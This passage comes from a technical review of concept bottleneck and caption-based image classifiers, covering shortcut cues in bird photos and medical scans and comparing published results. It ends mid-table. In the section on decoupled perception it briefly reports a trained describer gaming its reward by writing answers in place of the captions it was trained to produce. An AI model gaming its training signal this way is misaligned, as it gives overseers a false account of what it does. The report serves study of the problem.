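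SEG-MIL-CBM, the researchers' own model, divides the picture into segments, scores the concepts in each and learns which segments to rely on. It was more accurate than the ordinary direct model on the worst groups, but using segments accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, the full model's worst-group accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 68.7% for a version that treated the whole picture as one segment.

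The segmented model still used the background. In a test on 1,000 Waterbirds pictures, restricting it to foreground segments raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%.

### Deleting the concepts that name the background

One advantage of a readable description is that a person can find "lake" on the list and delete it. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* with two kinds of predictor, both using CLIP scores and about ten concepts per class. The linear predictor multiplies each score by a weight. The Hoeffding predictor learns a curve for each concept, so a concept's effect can rise sharply at some score and then level off.

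The first test used a five-class task from Metashift in which most training pictures of beds contain cats and the test pictures contain dogs. Deleting the concept "cat" without retraining lowered the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, but the Hoeffding model's only from 87% to 82%. Across six shifts of this kind, deleting the spurious concepts lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear model and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the Hoeffding model.

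Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model relied entirely on the shortcut. But the beds in the test pictures had dogs on them, and the model recognised 78% of those beds before the deletion. If the model depended on the "cat" score, that score must also have been fairly high for pictures of dogs, perhaps because it responded to pets or bedrooms in general. The name "cat" therefore probably described the concept poorly.

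On Waterbirds, the researchers sorted the concepts by hand into those about birds, such as "duck-like body", and those about backgrounds, such as "harbor". Deleting the background concepts without retraining lowered the linear model's overall accuracy from 67.8% to 50.0%, no better than guessing, and the Hoeffding model's from 70.4% to 61.4%. The Hoeffding model then classified most birds as landbirds. Its accuracy rose to 97.7% for landbirds on water but fell to 36.1% for waterbirds on water.

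Retraining the predictors on the bird concepts alone gave better results:

| Model | Overall, % | Landbirds on water, % | Waterbirds on land, % | Waterbirds on water, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all concepts | 67.8 | 61.2 | 22.1 | 88.3 |
| Linear, retrained on bird concepts | 71.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 77.3 |
| Hoeffding, all concepts | 70.4 | 58.0 | 34.9 | 89.3 |
| Hoeffding, retrained on bird concepts | 72.7 | 68.1 | 41.3 | 82.7 |

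Bénard and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as confirmation that bird concepts are sufficient for robust classification. Even with only bird concepts, both models were over 40 points more accurate on waterbirds shown on water than on waterbirds shown on land, so the background must still have affected the scores of those concepts. CLIP compares each phrase with the whole picture, so a lake may raise the score for "duck-like body". One of the concepts the paper counts as being about birds, "tree-clinging-like body", even includes the word "tree".

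Ordinary retraining doesn't correct this, because the background still predicts the label in the training data. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, saw the same problem in a Post-hoc CBM. At first, the model's main concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After users deleted spurious concepts and the model underwent ordinary retraining, "bamboo" appeared among the main concepts instead.

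Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It scores every training picture on those concepts, then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. Each picture gets the weight η/(1 − η), where η is the estimated probability that its pair is shuffled, so pictures that go against the usual pattern count for more.

For example, suppose there are equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of each are on their usual background. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 25/47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 25/2.5, or 10. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label.

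Finally, CBDebug blends images of the deleted concepts into pictures that fit the usual pattern, such as bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water. Six people chose which concepts to delete, and the table gives the average worst-group accuracy of the Post-hoc CBM.

| Treatment | Waterbirds, worst group, % | Metashift, worst group, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 13.9 | 73.9 |
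| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Deletion and retraining with new weights | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| Full CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 |

The new weights account for most of the improvement on Waterbirds. Blending in images helped further on Metashift but not on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds results also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the full method.

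When a language model rather than people chose the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 58.3%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the Post-hoc CBM's predictor, so the describer's scores did not change. The description helped because it let people name the cue without labeling the background of each training picture. Where such labels exist, a direct model can use them to get better results. In Eisenberg and colleagues' comparison, the best direct method with group labels reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds.

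## Whether hospital and patient cues pass through: the medical experiments

In a medical scan, cues to the hospital or the patient's age lie in the same pixels as the signs of disease, so they can't be cut away like a background. Networks pick them up easily. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, collect examples from earlier work. One group's pneumonia classifiers could identify the hospital from more than 99.9% of X-rays. Another group's hip-fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78, which fell to 0.52 once the researchers matched patient details and hospital routines. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Chance is 0.5, so the model had apparently learned little about fractures.

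### How KnoBo works

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, ran the broadest test of whether a description keeps such cues out. They argue that image networks lack suitable built-in assumptions for medical scans. As evidence, they trained linear classifiers on the output of a network with random weights. Accuracy was higher than with raw pixels for everyday photographs (30.7% against 16.0%) but lower for X-rays (50.6% against 53.2%). This is weak support, because every model in their main comparison had already trained on medical images. Their remedy, KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), supplies the missing assumptions in words.

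To build its list of concepts, KnoBo first uses the names of the diseases to retrieve passages from 5.5 million articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. GPT-4 turns the passages into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Each question must be about something visible in the image and must not name the disease. The questions then become search terms for more passages. Yang and colleagues aimed for 200 questions and kept the 150 that a model could answer most accurately from the images.

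Each question has its own recogniser. The X-ray recognisers learn from MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection of scans with radiologists' reports. For each question, a language model labels 2,000 reports by whether they imply a "yes". A logistic regression then learns to predict those labels from the features of a frozen image network. The skin images have no such reports, so GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, writes captions for 56,590 of them.

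The describer consists of 150 recognisers, which never train on the images in which a cue is correlated with the diagnosis. In the TravelingBirds test, by contrast, the describers learned their attributes from photographs with misleading backgrounds.

The predictor is linear and does train on the misleading images, but a penalty limits what it can learn from them. For each pair of concept and diagnosis, a language model says whether the link should be positive (+1) or negative (−1). If w is the predictor's weight and s the expected sign, the penalty is the average of

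|tanh(w) − s|

over all pairs, where tanh squashes the weight to between −1 and 1. When the expected sign is +1, a weight of 1 costs 0.24 and a weight of −1 costs 1.76. The penalty falls to zero only as every concept approaches full weight in the expected direction. It therefore pulls the predictor towards a simple vote among the concepts, a rule that would owe nothing to the misleading images.

### Ten cues that reverse

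Yang and colleagues built five X-ray datasets and five skin datasets, each with two classes. In training, all images of one class come from one group of patients, and all images of the other class come from another. The test set reverses the pairing. In the sex dataset for X-rays, for example, one lung condition appears only in men during training and only in women at test time. The other X-ray cues are age (30 or under versus 60 or over), race, position (standing or lying down), and which of two public collections the scan came from. The skin datasets separate benign from malignant lesions, and their cues are sex, age, place on the body, skin colour, and hospital (Barcelona or Vienna).

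The test sets are balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that relied on the cue alone would have 100% ID accuracy and 0% OOD accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets of each type, and accuracy on five ordinary datasets with random splits and no deliberate cue.

| Model | X-ray ID, % | X-ray OOD, % | Ordinary X-rays, % | Skin ID, % | Skin OOD, % | Ordinary skin images, % |
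|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Language-shaped learning | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

The paper's headline result is that KnoBo beats fine-tuned models by 32.4 points on the confounded datasets. That figure is the average of its OOD leads over the fine-tuned transformer, 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin images. The transformer has the lowest OOD accuracy of the baselines on both kinds of image. KnoBo's lead over a linear probe on the same pretrained network is smaller, at 28.1 points on X-rays and 18.4 on skin images.

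Much of that lead appears without a bottleneck. Language-shaped learning trains the image network on KnoBo's concept labels but then predicts from the network's features, not from concept scores. It beats the linear probe by 24.4 points on X-rays (87% of KnoBo's lead) and by 7.0 points on skin (38%).

KnoBo's average on the five skin datasets should be 71.9%. The published figure, 70.5%, leaves out the hospital dataset. On the other four, language-shaped learning averages 66.9% and the linear probe about 58.4%, so language-shaped learning achieves about 70% of KnoBo's gain over the linear probe without a bottleneck. Most of the difference between KnoBo and language-shaped learning on skin comes from the hospital dataset.

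### Which cues still get through

The separate OOD scores vary far more than the averages suggest. The last column gives KnoBo's ID accuracy for comparison.

| Cue | Linear probe, OOD % | Language-shaped learning, OOD % | KnoBo, OOD % | KnoBo, ID % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 46.7 | 74.3 | 78.6 | 88.6 |
| X-ray: age | 11.4 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 88.8 |
| X-ray: position | 17.0 | 39.0 | 45.3 | 95.7 |
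| X-ray: race | 71.4 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
| X-ray: collection | 6.8 | 31.8 | 52.3 | 91.6 |
| Skin: sex | 69.7 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| Skin: age | 60.7 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 88.0 |
| Skin: place on body | 37.2 | 50.2 | 58.8 | 80.7 |
| Skin: colour | 65.8 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 89.2 |
| Skin: hospital | 27.1 | 27.9 | 77.5 | 88.2 |

On X-rays with age or position as the cue, KnoBo does worse than chance. It does far better than the linear probe in both cases, but the cue still passes through KnoBo's description.

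Because the cue reverses completely, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much a model relies on it. Suppose a model answers a share s of the images from the cue alone and the rest from the disease, with accuracy a. Its ID accuracy is then s + (1 − s)a and its OOD accuracy is (1 − s)a, so the difference is s. Real models mix the two kinds of evidence within one image, but by this estimate KnoBo answers about half the images from the cue when the cue is age or position. The share is 11% when the cue is the hospital in the skin images and 5% when it is race.

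This pattern makes sense if the bottleneck blocks cues that have no counterpart in the list of findings. A difference in cameras between Barcelona and Vienna probably doesn't resemble any dermatological concept, but an old chest does show more of the findings on the list. Position can also imitate a finding, since the heart tends to look larger when the patient is lying down. A recogniser can then detect a finding as it was trained to from the reports and still reveal the cue. KnoBo's advantage over language-shaped learning is largest for hospital and collection, at 49.6 and 20.5 points. For age on X-rays, KnoBo is 15 points worse.

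Even when the collection is the cue, KnoBo scores 52.3%, barely above chance. A hospital could not rely on a model like this, although the complete reversal in these tests is harsher than most real shifts.

### What each part contributes, and what it costs

Yang and colleagues removed parts of KnoBo in turn. The figures are averages over the same datasets as before.

| Version | X-ray ID, % | X-ray OOD, % | Skin ID, % | Skin OOD, % |
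|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |
| CLIP similarity scores in place of trained recognisers | 87.8 | 51.5 | 83.7 | 69.4 |
| No penalty on the predictor's weights | 91.6 | 48.1 | 86.5 | 69.1 |

The penalty adds 10.7 points of OOD accuracy on X-rays. Without it, KnoBo is still 17.4 points ahead of the linear probe, but 7 points behind language-shaped learning. On skin images, the penalty makes little difference. The penalty depends on the bottleneck because a language model can tell whether a named concept like "lung opacity" should count for or against a diagnosis, which nobody can do for the 212th number in an image embedding.

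The medical documents matter less than the paper's title implies. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without reading any documents, the average of ID and OOD accuracy on X-rays was 72.9%, compared with 74.3% using PubMed and 72.0% using textbooks. On skin images, the average was 78.4% without documents and 78.3% with PubMed. Two medical students rated sampled questions from every source as highly relevant to diagnosis, but rated them lower on whether a person could check the answer in the image.

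KnoBo's in-distribution accuracy on the confounded datasets is 5.5 points below the linear probe's on X-rays and 5.9 points below on skin. These gaps overstate how much accuracy KnoBo loses, because the confounding cue gives the correct answer in distribution. On ordinary datasets, KnoBo trails the probe by only 0.7 points on X-rays but by 4.7 on skin, where it is also 6.2 points behind the fine-tuned transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute the skin gap to the machine-written captions. The X-ray average includes a larger loss on one four-way COVID-19 dataset, where KnoBo scored 88.0% and the linear probe 94.9%.

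Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, use expert knowledge of the links in a stricter way. A radiologist marked which of 11 findings each of six diagnostic labels can produce, and the model may use only those links. Each disease j that is present has its own chance η of causing a finding, and λ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason:

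P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × ∏(1 − ηⱼ).

If pneumonia causes opacities with probability 0.6, heart failure causes them with probability 0.3, and λ is 0.1, a patient with both diseases has opacities with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.75. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the predicted findings.

The AUROC was 0.797 with the radiologist's links, 0.763 with links learned freely from the data, and 0.683 for a plain image classifier built on the same type of network. Restricting the links to plausible ones thus improved the AUROC even without a shift. But all the images came from MIMIC-CXR, so the experiment gives no evidence about other hospitals.

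### A side channel undoes the benefit

Yang and colleagues also tested a hybrid, a Post-hoc CBM that combines KnoBo's 150 concepts with a second predictor that uses the image features directly. Its OOD accuracy was 30.6% on X-rays and 52.0% on skin images, each within 0.1 points of the linear probe's. The cue in the image features predicted the training labels almost perfectly, so training did not push the hybrid to rely on the concepts instead.

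Predicting only from concept scores is not enough to make a model robust. LaBo, the method from *Language in a Bottle*, does this, yet it reached only 34.8% on X-rays and 51.4% on skin images. Yang and colleagues point out that LaBo selects its concepts separately for each dataset using the training images, so the cue can influence which concepts LaBo keeps. On the skin dataset where the cue was the hospital, LaBo scored 8.6%, lower than the fine-tuned transformer's 10.0%.

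In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues proposed a design meant to avoid shortcuts while learning from more than the known concepts. It assumes that the shortcut doesn't affect the known concepts. KnoBo's results for age and position suggest that this assumption is often false for medical findings.

### Smaller tests with similar cues

An earlier experiment had even more mixed results. In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for visual signs of each disease and used BioViL, a medical counterpart of CLIP, to score how well each image matched them. A linear layer then predicted the diagnosis from at most a few dozen scores.

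In one of their datasets, every normal training X-ray came from a patient aged 16 or under and every abnormal one from a patient aged 70 or over, and the test set reversed this pairing. In a second version, 10% of the training images broke the pattern. A third dataset used sex as the cue. In the fourth, the model had to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, and the other pneumonia cases came from one medical system in training and a different one in the test. The table gives accuracy after each shift.

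| Cue | Linear probe, % | Linear probe with dropout, % | Post-hoc CBM with side channel, % | Label-free CBM, % | Yan and colleagues' CBM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 71.6 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| Age | 9.4 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 32.9 | 50.7 |
| Age, with exceptions | 13.7 | 28.6 | 16.7 | 35.8 | 53.4 |
| Medical system | 51.1 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 47.4 | 62.4 |

With age as the cue, predicting from a description raised accuracy from the linear probe's 9.4% to 50.7%, a gain of 41.3 points. The model no longer sorted patients almost perfectly by age, but its diagnoses on this two-way test were no better than chance. Dropout, which hides a random part of the features during training, raised the probe's accuracy to 19.0%, so some of the gain may come from giving the predictor less information. The hybrid again stayed close to the probe.

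The list of concepts also made a large difference when age was the cue. Yan and colleagues tried five lists, and the best scored 50.7%. Descriptions by radiologists scored 44.8%, and a list that GPT-4 extracted from real X-ray reports scored 38.5%. With sex as the cue, all five lists scored between 78.7% and 79.6%. On four ordinary datasets, the concept model came within 0.4 points of the linear probe on two and beat it by almost 2 points on the other two. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that the method loses much of its ID accuracy on confounded data.

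*Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (Alukaev, Kiselev et al., 2023) uses radiology reports to help a model find its own concepts. During training, one network processes the X-ray and another processes its report, and each predicts the diagnosis through a short list of yes-or-no values. The training objective also rewards agreement between the two lists, which discourages the image network from using anything the report cannot express. After training, only the image network is needed.

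In the robustness test of the report-guided model, every training image had the correct class number printed in its corner, and the test images had no number. On X-rays, the model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.02 higher than the standard model's. On ordinary X-rays it was 0.03 lower, at 0.74 against 0.77. Removing a cue is a milder test than reversing it, because a missing cue doesn't push the model towards the wrong answer. The small gain is therefore hard to compare with KnoBo's.

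### Scans from other sources

Deliberate reversals show whether a model uses a cue, but a hospital buying a model needs to know how well it will work on its own patients. Recent evidence on this is less favourable to bottlenecks.

Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, made one of the few direct comparisons. They added a bottleneck of 34 clinical concepts to an existing model for ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic, then tested both versions on 164 in-distribution samples and 644 out-of-distribution ones. In distribution, the bottleneck lowered accuracy from 89% to 85%. Out of distribution, accuracy was 74% with the bottleneck and 73% without it, and AUROC was 0.839 with it and 0.840 without it. Each accuracy difference is only six or seven samples. The bottleneck narrowed the accuracy gap between the two test sets, mostly by lowering accuracy in distribution.

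Thapa and colleagues then searched for changes to the concept scores that would correct the model's mistakes, and retrained the predictor on the corrected scores. OOD accuracy rose to 75.3%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.839. However, *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* notes that correcting concepts by hand on unfamiliar medical images often requires specialist knowledge and doesn't consistently improve accuracy.

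*RadPRISM* (2026) presents a model that learned 19 concepts from structured radiology reports. The model transferred well to CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from another institution, with an average AUROC of 0.861 and no training on CheXpert's labels. CARZero, a vision-language model designed for this kind of task, averaged 0.025 higher. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the concepts.

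Wu and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 376,194 short observations extracted from CT reports. Their system, ACT, represents a scan by how well each observation fits it. They tested it on a type of chest CT that its image network had never trained on, using the scans to predict 221 diagnoses taken from patients' records. With a linear predictor, ACT's average AUROC was 0.709, compared with 0.662 for CT-CLIP, another model trained on scans and reports. ACT uses too many observations to be a narrow bottleneck, and the study did not isolate the effect of describing the scan in words.

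The observations did let Wu and colleagues see what the predictors relied on. For each diagnosis, they looked up the observation that best matched the predictor. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries was the best match for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. A radiologist could confirm calcified arteries on the scan, but they are also more common in older people. The predictors may have been using them to estimate age, much as KnoBo's concepts let information about age through.

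A named concept can also indicate that doctors already suspected illness. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that one of the main concepts a model used to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These usually show that someone thought the patient was ill. Even if a model recognised wires perfectly at every hospital, a predictor that relied on them would still fail wherever staff attached monitors to different kinds of patients.

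To exclude irrelevant clues of this kind, Wu and colleagues restricted ACT to observations that clinicians had specified as relevant. The average AUROC across 86 diagnoses was 0.751, compared with 0.741 before, so the relevant observations were enough to match the original accuracy. Both figures come from the same collection of scans, where calcified arteries remain as useful a clue as before, so we can't tell from them whether the restricted version would be more robust on scans from elsewhere. Enouen and Galhotra did test their method, which deletes concepts and retrains the model, under a shift in skin images, and it improved accuracy on the worst group there too.

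## Whether words carry enough information

Text can easily carry enough information to name a class. Choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, and a single word from a vocabulary of 32,768 can carry 15. A caption of ten such words could carry up to 150 bits, enough for the class, the background and much else. The usefulness of a description therefore depends on which details the describer includes and whether they are correct.

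### Text trained for accuracy

*Seeing in Words* builds a strict free-text bottleneck from BLIP, a captioning model that combines an image network with a language model. The researchers feed the language model soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that training can adjust freely, in place of the words that would normally start a caption. For each soft prompt, the language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary.

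During training, the model averages the embeddings of all the words at each position, weighted by their probabilities, because the training signal can't pass back through the choice of a single word. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the mean over all positions. Training updates only the soft prompts and this classifier. At test time, the model picks the most probable word at each position, and the classifier receives only the mean of those words' embeddings, so word order doesn't affect the prediction.

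The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on corrupted copies of it.

| Text the linear head receives | Clean, % | Gaussian noise, % | Impulse noise, % | Defocus blur, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP's ordinary captions | 42.8 | 40.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| Trained text | 67.1 | 64.8 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Trained text, with a penalty for similar words | 68.9 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| Trained text, no word repeated | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.4 | 59.7 |

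The best version loses only 2.5 points under Gaussian noise, but the paper has no ordinary classifier for comparison. If a linear probe on BLIP's image features also lost 2.5 points, the words would have added no robustness. The corrupted-image tests of concept scores did include a linear probe, which made it possible to see how much of the damage came from the underlying network. The paper also doesn't give the strength of the corruptions, and it leaves images from other domains to future work.

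Predictions from the basic trained text are about 24 points more accurate than predictions from ordinary captions, but the text barely describes the image. For a picture of a trombone, the model wrote "there musician trombone trombone trombone". For an English springer, a kind of spaniel, it wrote "there dog span span" and then "bern" five times. These are presumably fragments of "spaniel" and "Bernese", which is a different breed. For a picture labeled "lab coat", BLIP's caption mentioned three people in a lab, while the trained text consisted mostly of "oyster" and "aquarium".

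Training rewards any word that helps the linear head separate the classes, whatever the word means, so the text can become a code in which words don't carry their usual meanings. Repetition can also carry information because the linear head receives an average over the words. A word that appears five times counts for more than one that appears twice, much as a high concept score counts for more than a low one. Banning repeated words lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 62.1%, but the ban also changed how the model generated its text, which may explain part of the drop.

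A code of this kind undermines the argument that human vocabulary steers a model towards useful properties, because that argument depends on words keeping their ordinary meanings. If "oyster" only marks a class, the describer can produce it in response to any cue in the picture, including the background.

### Keeping the text readable

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2025), in *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, use a penalty to keep the text readable. Their describer is also a captioning model, either BLIP or the larger LLaVA, but they train the describer itself as well as the predictor. For each picture x, a frozen copy of the original captioner writes a reference caption r. Training then minimises

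classification loss − λ log p(r | x),

where p(r | x) is the probability that the describer would write the reference caption, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference has four words and the describer gives each a probability of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the penalty is 0.28. If the describer drifts towards a code and each probability falls to 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.92.

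In most of the experiments, the predictor receives the image features along with the text, so information can reach it without passing through the text. Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested a predictor that receives only the text. The table gives the accuracy of both predictors on ImageNet, the CUB bird dataset and a collection of aircraft photographs.

| Describer | ImageNet, text only, % | ImageNet, text and image, % | Birds, text only, % | Birds, text and image, % | Aircraft, text only, % | Aircraft, text and image, % |
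|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, frozen | 10.0 | 56.0 | 5.5 | 68.0 | 4.0 | 45.2 |
| BLIP, trained | 18.3 | 67.8 | 19.5 | 81.0 | 24.4 | 74.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, frozen | 64.0 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 59.2 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained | 71.4 | 73.0 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 78.8 |

BLIP's descriptions alone are nearly useless. LLaVA's come within about 2 points of text and image together on ImageNet and birds, but fall almost 15 points behind on aircraft. How well the model describes images therefore matters far more than any general limit on what words can convey. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained directly on LLaVA's image features, so we can't tell whether predicting from text lowered or raised accuracy.

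The 10.0% for frozen BLIP is also far below the 42.8% that *Seeing in Words* obtained from BLIP's captions on the same dataset with a different predictor and training procedure. A low score can therefore mean that the predictor failed to use what the text contained, so these figures are only lower limits on the information in a caption.

A high score can also be misleading, because the training procedure doesn't remove class names from the text. If LLaVA names the species in its caption, it has already classified the image, and the predictor only has to copy the answer.

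Without the penalty, the text became meaningless repetition. The description of a flycatcher was a row of 2s, and that of a lynx was the word "when" over and over. Yet with the side channel open, accuracy on ImageNet was still 66.6%, compared with 67.8% for the version with readable text. On birds it fell further, from 81.0% to 61.9%, but that is still high for telling apart 200 species with such descriptions, so the predictor was evidently relying on the image.

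Yamaguchi and Nishida tested this reliance by replacing the text at test time. Accuracy on birds was 81.0% with the original text, 44.4% with random text, and 82.2% with human-written descriptions. They conclude that the prediction depends largely on the text. The text does matter, but accuracy with random text was still more than twice what BLIP's trained text achieved without the image. Random text is also unlike anything in the predictor's training data, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

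All the test pictures came from the same datasets as the training pictures, so the experiments give no direct evidence about distribution shift. The sample captions give a reason for caution because they describe the scenery. One flycatcher sits "on a wire fence with leaves on the side", and one truck drives through snow. Yamaguchi and Nishida also report the predictor's attention score for each phrase, a rough guide to the phrase's influence on the prediction. For one aircraft, "another plane in the background" scored 0.34 and the aircraft itself 0.31. For the flycatcher, the leaves and the fence together scored 0.53 and the bird 0.39.

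The penalty encourages the model to mention the setting, because the frozen captioner learned from ordinary captions, which usually do. Keeping the text readable prevents the model from writing in a code, but it also keeps background details such as fences and snow in the description.

### When text beats an image classifier

Predicting from captions can match predicting directly from images, even when the captioner has had no training on the task. Udo and Koshinaka sorted disaster photographs from social media into seven types, such as earthquakes and floods. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the text from each of four captioners, and compared the results with those of four image classifiers.

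| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on disaster types, % |
|---|---|
| Captions from a small, older captioner | 42.4 |
| BLIP captions | 70.6 |
| BLIP-2 captions | 78.1 |
| CLIP Interrogator text | 85.1 |
| Photograph, best image classifier | 84.2 |

On a second task, grading the damage, the same text scored 79.9% and the best image classifier 79.0%.

The best-performing text came from CLIP Interrogator, a tool for writing prompts for image generators. It appears to start with a BLIP caption and then add phrases from a list of about 100,000, choosing those that CLIP rates as the best fit. For an image of a stormy sea, it added more than a dozen, including "towering waves" and "rough water". The output is closer to a list of concepts, each present or absent, than to an ordinary caption. Some phrases were irrelevant, such as "movie poster".

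CLIP also learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which the image classifiers did not have. A linear probe on CLIP's features would show whether the words themselves helped, but the study doesn't include one. The lead of about one point shows that a text-only predictor can be competitive on this task. Because the study has no shifted test set, it gives no evidence that such a predictor is more robust.

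### Captions for a reader who cannot see the picture

The loss from replacing a picture with a caption is easier to measure when the questions cover everything in the picture. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, about 50 per image. A vision model described each image without knowing the questions, and a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered them from the description. The table shows how many points each vision model lost compared with answering from the image itself.

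| Vision model | Everyday photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Scenes for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, so it could detect nearly everything needed to answer them. Accuracy was about 9 points lower on average when Qwen2.5-72B answered from GPT-5's captions instead. The drop was smallest for shopping pages, which already contain a lot of text, and largest for scenes that a robot might have to act in. A small part of the drop may come from the change of model, since Qwen2.5-72B was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 when both answered from the same captions.

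Longer captions helped only up to a point. Lengthening them from 21 words to 317 raised scores by an average of 33.8 points, but lengthening them from 317 to 471 added only 0.35. Giving the vision models a list of aspects to cover lowered scores by 10.8 points compared with asking for a long caption. The models tended to fill in the list like a form and described less. Longer captions helped least with the robot scenes, where Yang and colleagues think the models had failed to extract the information at all.

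These losses probably overstate the problem for a classifier. A caption that must answer 50 questions that aren't known in advance has to cover the whole picture, while a description for a bird classifier only has to include what distinguishes the species. Covering the whole picture also means describing the background, so a more complete caption tends to make the classifier less robust.

A describer can instead write for a particular question. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for visual problems in maths, science and logic. A vision model writes a tentative solution and a caption relevant to the question, and a separate language model that never receives the image works out the answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the describer and Qwen3-8B as the reasoner, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 53.2%, compared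 with 42.0% for the describer alone.

Most of that gain probably comes from the stronger reasoner, because the gain shrank when the describer was a better reasoner. With the 32-billion-parameter version of the same vision model, the average rose only from 52.2% to 55.9%, and the score on one benchmark, MMMU, fell from 69.0% to 67.8%. The describer also passes on its tentative solution, so the reasoner receives an answer along with the description. These benchmarks measure ordinary problem-solving, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the system would perform under distribution shift.

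Training brought back the problem of codes in a new form. Gou and colleagues rewarded the describer whenever its caption led the reasoner to the right answer. The describer learned to solve the problem itself and write the solution instead of a caption. Gou and colleagues had to reduce the reward for correct answers when the describer's text contained no caption. As in *Seeing in Words*, rewarding only the final answer did not encourage description.

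### What is hard to put into words

Some details are hard to convey to a text-only predictor in words, even when the describer detects them. Faces are the classic example. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who had described a face were worse at picking it out of a line-up later, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews the attempts to repeat this finding. The original experiments found a drop of 22 to 25 percentage points in correct identifications. When people described the face straight after seeing it, 31 laboratories found a drop of 4 points. When people waited 20 minutes before describing it, as in the original experiments, 22 laboratories found a drop of 16 points.

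The people in these experiments had their memory of the face as well as the description, but their words seem to have interfered with that memory. In another experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, people saw a drawing of two circles joined by a bar, labeled "eyeglasses" for some and "dumbbell" for others. When they later redrew it from memory, their drawings looked more like the object named in the label. A predictor that receives only the word is in a worse position because it has no access to the drawing.

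In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) repeated the face test on the vision models of the time. Each of the 500 problems showed one face and five candidates, one of whom was the same person. The people in all six images had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, hair length, hair colour and hair type. A predictor given only those seven attributes could do no better than chance, 20%. The models were given the images, and the experiment tested whether writing out their reasoning first would help.

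| Model | Direct answer, % | After written reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|
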